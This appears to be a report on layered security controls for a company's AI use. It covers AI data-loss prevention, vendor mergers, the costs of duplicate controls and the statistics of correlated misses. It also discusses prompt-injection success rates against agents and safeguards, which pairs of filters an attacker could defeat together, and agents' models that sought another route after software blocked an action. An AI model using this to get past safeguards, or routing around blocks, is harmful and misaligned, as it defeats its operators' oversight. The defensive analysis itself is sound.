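Suppose Tarn finds that nothing stops staff from putting identity numbers into a chatbot's desktop app. The relevant control is DLP for AI, which here has to run on the laptop or the network. Tarn's web gateway may already have a rule for this that nobody has switched on. Vendors also add features to existing products. In June, Cloudflare (2026) described a way for customers to define a sensitive topic in plain language and have the web gateway log or block matching prompts. A company that last checked its gateway's features a year earlier could buy something it already has.

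### Why the categories are converging

Many controls overlap because security vendors have bought AI security firms to add to their existing products. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists eight such purchases in 18 months and puts the total at more than $2 billion, though the individual prices, some of them estimates, add up to over $2.5 billion. The table shows some of those deals and several later ones.

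| Buyer | Main business | AI security firm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelOne | Endpoint | Prompt Security: checks on AI use | Agreed in 2025 |
| Palo Alto Networks | Network | Protect AI: model scanning and runtime protection | Completed in 2025 |
| Palo Alto Networks | Network | Koi: agents and extensions on endpoints | Completed in February 2026 |
| Palo Alto Networks | Network | Portkey: AI gateway | Completed in May 2026 |
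| Check Point | Network | Lakera: filters for models and agents | Completed |
| F5 | Application traffic | CalypsoAI: filters and test attacks | Completed |
| Fortinet | Network | Virtue AI: security for AI models and agents | Completed in 2026 |
| Google | Cloud | Wiz: cloud and AI security | Completed in March 2026 |

Frontier Enterprise's *F5 wraps up US$180M acquisition of CalypsoAI* and Infosecurity Magazine confirm the F5 and Google purchases. Fortinet already had a product for protecting language models when it bought Virtue AI, according to Help Net Security's *Fortinet expands AI security portfolio with Virtue AI acquisition*.

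There are technical reasons to combine these products. On 23 November 2026, CrowdStrike agreed to buy the network security company Zscaler for about $43.9 billion in shares. Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion*, reports that CrowdStrike's software focuses on what an agent does on a device, while Zscaler's sets rules for what it can access over the network. CrowdStrike plans to combine the records so that an investigator can compare an agent's activity on a laptop with the connections it made. The two kinds of record pass the test for different evidence, but customers will have to wait for the combination. Alspach (2026), in *CrowdStrike To Acquire Zscaler In $43.9B Blockbuster Cybersecurity Deal*, reports that the deal is expected to close between August 2027 and January 2028.

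The commercial reasons matter at least as much. CrowdStrike and Zscaler already share 2,000 customers, according to ABC News' *Crowdstrike to acquire Zscaler in $44B deal* (2026), so their products can work together without a merger. Otto reports that selling both companies' products under one contract would also give CrowdStrike access to about 8,000 Zscaler customers who don't currently buy from CrowdStrike. Forrester says companies that bought AI security firms also wanted skilled staff and a faster route to market, and didn't want to be the only major vendor with nothing to offer on AI.

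As a result, a company can acquire duplicate controls without choosing to. Forrester expected prompt filtering and DLP for AI to become part of customers' existing firewalls, endpoint products and SASE services. If Tarn's endpoint vendor, network vendor and cloud provider each add a prompt filter, Tarn will have three. One product may also cover several points on a prompt's route. According to Digitalisation World's *SentinelOne to acquire Prompt Security*, Prompt Security works in browsers, desktop applications and APIs, and includes a gateway for agents' tools.

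Vendor mergers don't necessarily reduce the number of products customers run. Kovacs (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, counted 37 cybersecurity deals announced in October 2026, but that figure doesn't measure how many products customers use. After buying Koi, Palo Alto Networks kept offering it as a separate product for use alongside a customer's existing EDR. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing the Agentic Endpoint* (2026) argues that ordinary endpoint tools often miss browser extensions, editor plug-ins and tool servers. If so, Koi adds coverage, but the customer still has another product to manage.

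### What duplicates cost

Separate products usually check a prompt one after another, so their delays add up. Cloudflare expected the detection models in the web gateway it sells to take less than a second for 90% of requests, and it runs them in parallel. Fiddler, an AI monitoring company that CrowdStrike agreed to buy in November, says the filters it sells add less than 80 milliseconds, according to CBINEWS's *CrowdStrike收购两家AI安全初创，据报耗资4.95亿美元* (2026).

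Checking replies can delay them. Cloudflare's AI gateway holds the whole reply until the model has finished and the DLP check is complete. If a reply takes 15 seconds to generate, the employee waits at least that long for the first word, instead of seeing text almost immediately. Tarn could avoid this by checking only prompts in the AI gateway, but then it would need another control to find identity numbers in replies.

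Duplicate controls also produce duplicate alerts. If the endpoint agent, web gateway and AI gateway are all set to report the Spanish number without blocking it, an analyst gets three alerts about a single paste. The analyst would have to work out from the times and contents that all three came from the same event. Buying from one vendor doesn't always solve this, since Cloudflare's two gateways keep separate logs.

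One control may disable another. Microsoft warns that its browser protections for a company's managed apps might not apply to users who are also covered by an endpoint data loss prevention policy or a Defender session policy. For the browser protections to work, the administrator has to exclude those users from the other policies. A team that uses all three could have less protection in the browser than it thinks.

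Exceptions cause conflicts too. Suppose Tarn's fraud team needs to put identity numbers into the chat page. Cloudflare's web gateway can allow this for one group of employees, but its AI gateway applies the same DLP policy to every request. The fraud team's prompt would pass the web gateway and fail at the AI gateway. Cloudflare suggests separate AI gateways for different policies, which solves the problem but gives Tarn another gateway to maintain.

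Logs meant to protect the identity number can create more copies of it. Cloudflare's web gateway can store the prompt and the reply, encrypted with a key from Cloudflare's customer so that Cloudflare can't read them. An AI gateway may store the prompt again, and an endpoint product may keep a third copy. Uber's endpoint product removes the secrets it recognises, then keeps its copy for 13 months. If the Spanish customer asks Tarn to delete their data, Tarn has to search all of these logs. It would be safer if most of the products recorded only that an identity number was present, and one well-protected log held the full text where investigators need it.

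Microsoft charges pay-as-you-go fees for both its browser protection for unmanaged apps and its network inspection. Vivian_Ma says the network fee depends on the number of requests the inspection captures. A company that sends the same prompts through both may pay twice to check them.

Finally, every inspector is another program that an attacker can target. A browser extension may need to read whatever an employee types, a web gateway has to decrypt traffic, and an AI gateway may hold the key to the model provider. Palo Alto Networks describes AI code-editor extensions that leaked code from 1.5 million developers, and a tool server that began forwarding users' emails to its creator after developers had installed it. Neither was a security product, but an inspector with similar access could do similar damage. softwareanalyst lists an April 2026 breach involving LiteLLM, the AI gateway that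 Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy imitated, in which a compromised component exposed sensitive training systems further down the supply chain.

### One platform or several?

A single platform could reduce some of these costs by combining alerts and policies. In Palo Alto Networks' announcement about Protect AI, Eric Moore of the technology contractor Leidos says organisations can rely on one vendor for AI risks from the model file to its behaviour in use. After buying Portkey, Palo Alto Networks (2026) argued that customers otherwise have to choose between a patchwork of specialised products and an older platform that is slow to catch up. Palo Alto Networks published both statements and sells such a platform, but integrating separate products is a burden for a business of Tarn's size.

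The main objection to using one platform is that it creates a single point of failure. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's endpoint software crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. An attacker who stole a platform administrator's account might be able to switch off the endpoint, network and AI controls together. A mistake in a shared rule would affect every product that uses it. CrowdStrike's chief business officer, Daniel Bernard, told Otto that the company wants to be "the operating system of security", but that customers don't have to buy only from CrowdStrike.

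The risk that two products will fail together depends on how many parts they share, so the number of vendors is a poor measure of it. A shared sign-in service or classifier can cause products from different vendors to fail together. Two products from one vendor can be fairly independent if they run in different places, with separate rules and administrator accounts.

Tarn could reasonably buy its browser, endpoint and web gateway checks from one vendor, since they mostly protect the same staff and benefit from shared alerts. It should keep the AI gateway's rules and administrator account separate, because the gateway is the only one of Tarn's own four checks that also protects the customer-service agent. The outbound firewall rule on that agent should be independent of all four, so that it still limits where data can go if they fail.

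## How much protection does an overlapping control add?

A second control helps only with the attacks that the first one misses. Its value therefore depends on how often both miss the same attack, which their separate catch rates don't show.

### The same two controls, three different results

Suppose Tarn's engineers run 100 test attacks on the customer-service agent. Control A catches 80 and control B catches 75. Together they could miss from 0 to 20.

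| How the misses line up | Missed by both | Caught by B after A missed |
|---|---|---|
| B catches everything that A misses | 0 | 20 |
| The misses are independent | 5 | 15 |
| B misses everything that A misses | 20 | 0 |

The last column is B's marginal coverage, which is what B catches that A missed. In the bottom row B adds nothing, although it catches 75% of attacks by itself. Boggs and Stolfo warned buyers about this in *ALDR* (2011) and proposed scoring a company's products as a group, by the share of test attacks that at least one product detects. A new product's marginal coverage is how much it raises that score.

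The number of extra attacks a control catches depends on which controls a company already has. If A and B miss attacks independently, adding B to A catches 15 more attacks, while adding A to B catches 20 more.

To find out which row applies, the engineers have to run every attack past both controls and record whether each control caught it. They should set both controls to report without blocking, because otherwise A's blocks would keep some attacks from reaching B. A test of 100 attacks gives only a rough answer. Even if no attack got past both controls, the true rate of joint misses could be as high as 3% (the 95% upper limit).

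### The formula for joint misses

If the misses are independent, B is as likely to miss an attack that A missed as any other attack. The joint miss rate is then the product of the two miss rates, here 20% × 25% = 5%. In general, if *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses, then:

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The correlation is positive when the controls tend to miss the same attacks and negative when each tends to catch what the other misses. For two controls that each miss 10% of attacks, the formula gives the following results.

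| Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0% |
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

With no correlation, the second control removes nine-tenths of the remaining misses. With a correlation of 0.5, it removes less than half.

A correlation below 1 doesn't prove that the second control adds anything, because the correlation can't reach 1 when the two controls' miss rates differ. In the bottom row of Tarn's test, B adds nothing, yet the correlation is only about 0.87.

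### Why controls tend to miss the same attacks

Engineers who build safety-critical software met this problem long before AI agents existed. Eckhardt and Lee showed why two versions of a program are unlikely to fail independently even if separate teams write them, although some engineers had hoped they would. Some inputs are harder than others, and a hard input is more likely to make both versions fail.

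In their model, *θ*(*x*) is the chance that a version fails on input *x*. For any one input, the two versions fail independently, so the chance that both fail is *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

P(both fail) = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the two teams never met and shared no code.

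Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied this reasoning to tools that detect intruders. Two different tools may find different attacks hard, so the variance becomes a covariance, which measures how far the attacks that one tool tends to miss are also the ones the other tends to miss. If *Q*ₐ and *Q*ᵦ are the tools' average miss rates, then:

P(both miss) = *Q*ₐ*Q*ᵦ + covariance of *θ*ₐ and *θ*ᵦ

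In some software experiments, the covariance was far larger than the product of the individual failure probabilities. But it can also be negative, and Littlewood and Strigini cite an experiment on methods of finding software faults in which combinations did better than they would have if the methods were independent.

Suppose 80% of the injections sent to Tarn's agent are copies of ones published online, and attackers have reworded the other 20%. Tarn's filter misses 5% of the copies and 80% of the reworded ones, so it misses 20% overall. The table compares three possible second controls, each of which also misses 20% overall. For any single attack, each control's result is independent of the filter's.

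| Second control | Copies it misses | Reworded attacks it misses | Both controls miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A similar filter | 5% | 80% | 13% |
| An outbound allow list | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| A control designed for reworded attacks | 25% | 0% | 1% |

All three controls would get the same score in a product test that reported only averages. The similar filter is the worst choice because it is weak against the same attacks as the first filter. The outbound rule ignores wording, so rewording an attack doesn't affect it, and its joint miss rate with the first filter is exactly what it would be if the two missed attacks independently. The last control's joint miss rate is lower than independence would give because all its misses are in the group that the first filter handles well.

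Littlewood and Strigini call this last approach "tailored diversity" and say each layer should be strongest against the threats most likely to get past the others. The two products with the best individual scores may therefore not be the best pair. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detection separately for each type of attack, and Tarn could do the same to fill in a table like this one.

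### Attackers choose the mix

The 13% in the table assumes that four in five attacks are copies. An attacker who notices that reworded injections work better will stop sending copies. The two similar filters together then miss 64% of attacks, while the filter and the outbound rule together miss 16%. With the control designed for reworded attacks, the attacker would do better to return to copies, but only 1.25% of them would succeed.

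Attackers can also choose a route with fewer controls. Suppose Tarn has two filters that together miss 1% of injections in text, but neither can read photos. If 95 of Tarn's 100 test attacks are text and five are photos, the average miss rate is about 6%, but an attacker who sends a photo gets past the filters every time.

For this reason, a measure of depth should be based on the easiest route for an attacker. *Measuring and Improving the Effectiveness of Defense-in-Depth Postures* (Mell, Shook and Harang, 2016) proposes measuring depth along a shortest path through a graph of possible attacks. A control that isn't on that path adds no depth, however well it works elsewhere. An attack can also bypass a layer's own defences by starting in another layer. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 such attacks on agents that handle money.

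Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues that each layer of a typical system has almost no strength, so adding layers doesn't help, and that security metrics are "chimeras for the foreseeable future". The results for filters under adaptive attack give this view some support. Nasr and colleagues' automated search beat three filters more than 90% of the time. Two filters that each failed 90% of the time would let 81% of attacks through, even if they failed independently.

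Littlewood and Strigini accept that such probabilities are often educated guesses, but think they are useful for comparing designs. Tarn's example supports this. The 13% figure is worthless as a forecast, because nobody knows next month's mix of attacks. But the outbound rule is a better second control than the similar filter if reworded attacks make up more than about 1.5% of the total, and Tarn can be fairly confident that they do.

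### What extra filters cost

Adding a filter can only increase the number of attacks caught, but it can also increase the number of harmless requests blocked. Suppose Tarn runs five filters and blocks a request if any of them flags it. If each wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests, independently of the others, the share blocked is:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

Out of 10,000 requests a day, about 960 would fail instead of 200. If all five filters flagged the same harmless requests, only 2% would still fail. Similar filters therefore add less protection than different ones, but also fewer false alarms.

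Tarn could instead block a request only when at least two filters flag it. If the filters' errors were independent, the share of harmless requests blocked would fall to about 0.4%, less than with a single filter. But more attacks would get through. If each of the five filters missed 80% of reworded injections, requiring two flags would let 74% through, compared with 33% when one flag is enough.

An outbound allow list adds almost no false alarms as long as it includes every address the agent needs. As a second control, it takes little work for the customer-service agent but would take more for the coding agent, which needs a longer list.

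### Overlap between ordinary security products

Boggs, Du and Stolfo, in *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth*, tested more than 40 security products on the same real attacks. In a drive-by download, visiting a web page is enough to infect a computer. The team opened links from live spam on deliberately vulnerable virtual machines. When a machine became infected, they saved the email, the web addresses, the network traffic and the malicious file. They then tested each product on the part it was built to check, so they could tell whether a spam filter and an antivirus program had caught the same attack.

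They sorted the attacks into 36 groups by how similar their emails were, and counted a group as detected only if the product caught every attack in it. The table starts with the best antivirus program, adds the best service that lists dangerous web domains, and then compares two options for a third product.

| Product | Groups it caught alone | Groups it added |
|---|---|---|
| Best antivirus program | 29 | 29 |
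| Best domain list | 22 | 4 |
| Third product: Snort, which inspects network traffic | 27 | 2 |
| Third product: SpamAssassin, a spam filter | 31 | 3 |

The domain list caught 22 groups, but only four of them were ones the antivirus program had missed. That is still a good result, because the antivirus program had missed only seven. Together the two products missed three groups, close to the 2.7 expected if they missed groups independently. SpamAssassin caught all three.

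Across all pairs of products, the correlations were slightly positive on average, and some were negative. Most of the products were antivirus engines that examined the same files, so two controls can analyze the same evidence and still miss different attacks. Boggs and colleagues suggest that vendors may have used different methods or not shared what they knew about new attacks.

However, a slight correlation matters more than they imply. Their example adds a product that detects 80% of attacks to one that detects 90%, with a correlation of 0.2, and they expect a combined rate slightly below 98%. The formula gives 95.6%, so the two products would miss 4.4% of attacks, more than twice the 2% expected with no correlation.

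The average product also detected more of the 36 groups over time, rising from 11.3 on the first scan to 27.3 after several weeks of repeated scans. A company that tests its controls with old attacks could therefore get much better results than it would against new ones. Tarn would have the same problem if it tested its filters with injections that had been online for months.

The test provides little evidence about targeted attacks because all the attacks came from mass spam, which also gave the spam filter an advantage. Boggs and colleagues didn't measure false alarms, so the best combination for catching attacks might have been too disruptive to use. On its *Security Metrics* page, Columbia University's IDS Lab dates the data to spring 2012 and warns that it is "ill suited" to testing current products. The method is more useful to Tarn than the numbers, since most tests still evaluate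 each control separately.

### Separating the model from the software around it

*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) applied a similar idea to AI agents. A test that reports only how many attacks succeeded can't show whether the model refused the others or the agent software blocked them, so Han recorded all the traffic between the software and the model. The study combined three agents (Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code) with five proprietary Chinese models across 1,000 runs. In each of the 900 main runs, another agent sent a message meant to make the target give up fictitious secret files.

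| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused, or did only the harmless part | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model began, then stopped on its own | 124 | 13.8% |
| The model complied, but the agent software blocked it | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 243 | 27.0% |

The third row gives the marginal coverage of the agent software. The models had already stopped 575 attacks, and the software blocked 82 of the remaining 325, or about a quarter. The study can't show how correlated the two layers are, because the software was never tested on the attacks that the models refused.

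Counting refusals alone would have given a misleading ranking. The models refused 35% of attacks in OpenClaw and 46% in Claude Code, yet 24% of attacks succeeded in OpenClaw and 45% in Claude Code. The model Kimi K2.7 Code complied with one type of attack in all 20 OpenClaw runs, but OpenClaw blocked the attack each time. With the same model, that type of attack succeeded in all 20 runs in Claude Code and in seven in Hermes.

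Twenty runs are too few to establish that OpenClaw always blocks this attack. The attack's true success rate could be as high as 14% (the 95% upper limit). OpenClaw with GLM-5.3 was the only one of the 15 combinations that stopped all three types of attack, so an attacker who failed with one type could usually try another. Han also found that when the software blocked an action, the model often tried to get the same result another way, so a block has to cover every route to that result.

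The two layers also affected each other. Attacks succeeded least often in Hermes, at 12%, and Hermes was the only agent that marked incoming messages as untrusted. When Han replaced this warning with neutral wording for one model and one type of attack, successes rose from 0 to 12 in 20 runs. Han deliberately chose a case in which Hermes did much better than the other agents, so the average effect is probably smaller. Still, the result suggests a model's refusal rate depends partly on the software it runs in. If Tarn changed its agent software but kept its model, it would have to test both again.

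The overall rates don't predict rates at real companies. Han designed the attacks to produce a spread of outcomes and kept each procedure fixed, whereas a real attacker could adapt. The attacker also had a credential that let it send the agents any task. Claude Code normally runs Anthropic's models and has no built-in support for the messaging protocol in the test, so its results are weak evidence of how the product performs as Anthropic sells it.

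An AI judge classified each run twice, and people settled the 94 cases where its judgements disagreed or it couldn't decide. Han acknowledges that the boundary between the two middle rows of the table isn't strictly defined. This affects the software's share, which would be 22.9% instead of 9.1% if the software had caused all the partial stops.

### System cards with and without safeguards

AI developers publish system cards, which report tests of a new model. If a card gives results for the same attacks with and without extra safeguards, the difference shows how much protection the safeguards add against those attacks.

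According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports how often attacks succeeded when the model operated a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them, so the safeguards cut the success rate by just over a quarter.

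That estimate may rest on as few as 14 scenarios, since the percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14. If so, the safeguards made the difference in three. Some scenarios must also have been much harder to attack than others, because someone making 200 independent attempts, each with a 17.8% chance of success, would almost certainly succeed.

In a coding environment, no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. The marginal coverage of an extra safeguard was therefore zero in that test, though it might still stop an attack that wasn't tested.

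Newer models resist more prompt injection attacks on their own, which leaves fewer for safeguards to stop. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports results from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan ran without safeguards specific to prompt injection. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. Most successes again came when the model was operating a computer through its screen, where attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time with 15 attempts.

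The runs labelled "without safeguards" still had Anthropic's standard blocking classifiers on, and in 23% of runs these passed the request to an older model. The results also depend on the set of attacks. The Decoder reported a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 on an earlier version of the benchmark. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model, after Anthropic added 670 attacks and nine scenarios. Fable 5.1 is no longer the latest version, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor in November.

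For Claude Code, Anthropic adds two layers that the Gray Swan results don't cover. Probes check tool results for injected instructions, and a classifier blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic says an attack would have to defeat both "independently". An attack does have to get past each layer, but their failures may still be correlated. The two layers examine different things, which should reduce that correlation.

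ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying that for Opus 5, the model, the probes and the classifier together bring the attack success rate down to "~0". This combined figure doesn't measure how much each layer contributes. If the model alone already stops nearly all attacks, the combined rate would be close to zero whether the probes and classifier were excellent or useless.

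Tarn's choice of model therefore affects how much protection a second control adds. On the same benchmark, between 24% and 53% of attackers succeeded within 15 attempts against most models from other developers. Suppose a second control stops three-quarters of the attackers who get past the model. It would prevent 37.5 successes per 100 attackers if half of them get past the model, but fewer than one if 1% do.

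### Which pairs are likely to fail together?

Two language-model judges that read the same message are the most worrying pair, because both rely on wording the attacker chooses. There is also evidence that the same attack often works on different models. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan built its benchmark from 1,804 attacks that had transferred well between models. Those attacks targeted agents, so they don't give a failure rate for pairs of judges, but they show attackers don't always need a new injection for each model.

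Using judges from two companies may help, as it sometimes did with antivirus engines, but Tarn shouldn't assume that it will. An attacker could also try injections on a publicly available judge, then send Tarn only the ones that got past it.

| Pair | What could defeat both |
|---|---|
| Two judges reading the same message | One persuasive piece of text |
| An input filter and a judge that sees only the agent's actions | An injection with ordinary wording that leads to a plausible action |
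| An input filter and an outbound allow list | An injection the filter misses, if it sends data to a permitted destination |
| An input filter and a refund rule | An injection the filter misses, if it asks for a refund the rule allows |

In the last two pairs, persuasive wording defeats only the filter. Failures of the two controls in each pair should have a low correlation across most attacks, but for some types of attack, the other control adds no protection when the filter fails. For example, if a customer tricks the agent into putting another customer's address in a chat reply, the outbound rule doesn't apply, so only the filter could prevent the disclosure.

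A second filter would help somewhat against that attack, but it would probably share some of the first filter's weaknesses. Tarn would do better to use delegated tokens, since the agent can't leak an address it can't retrieve.
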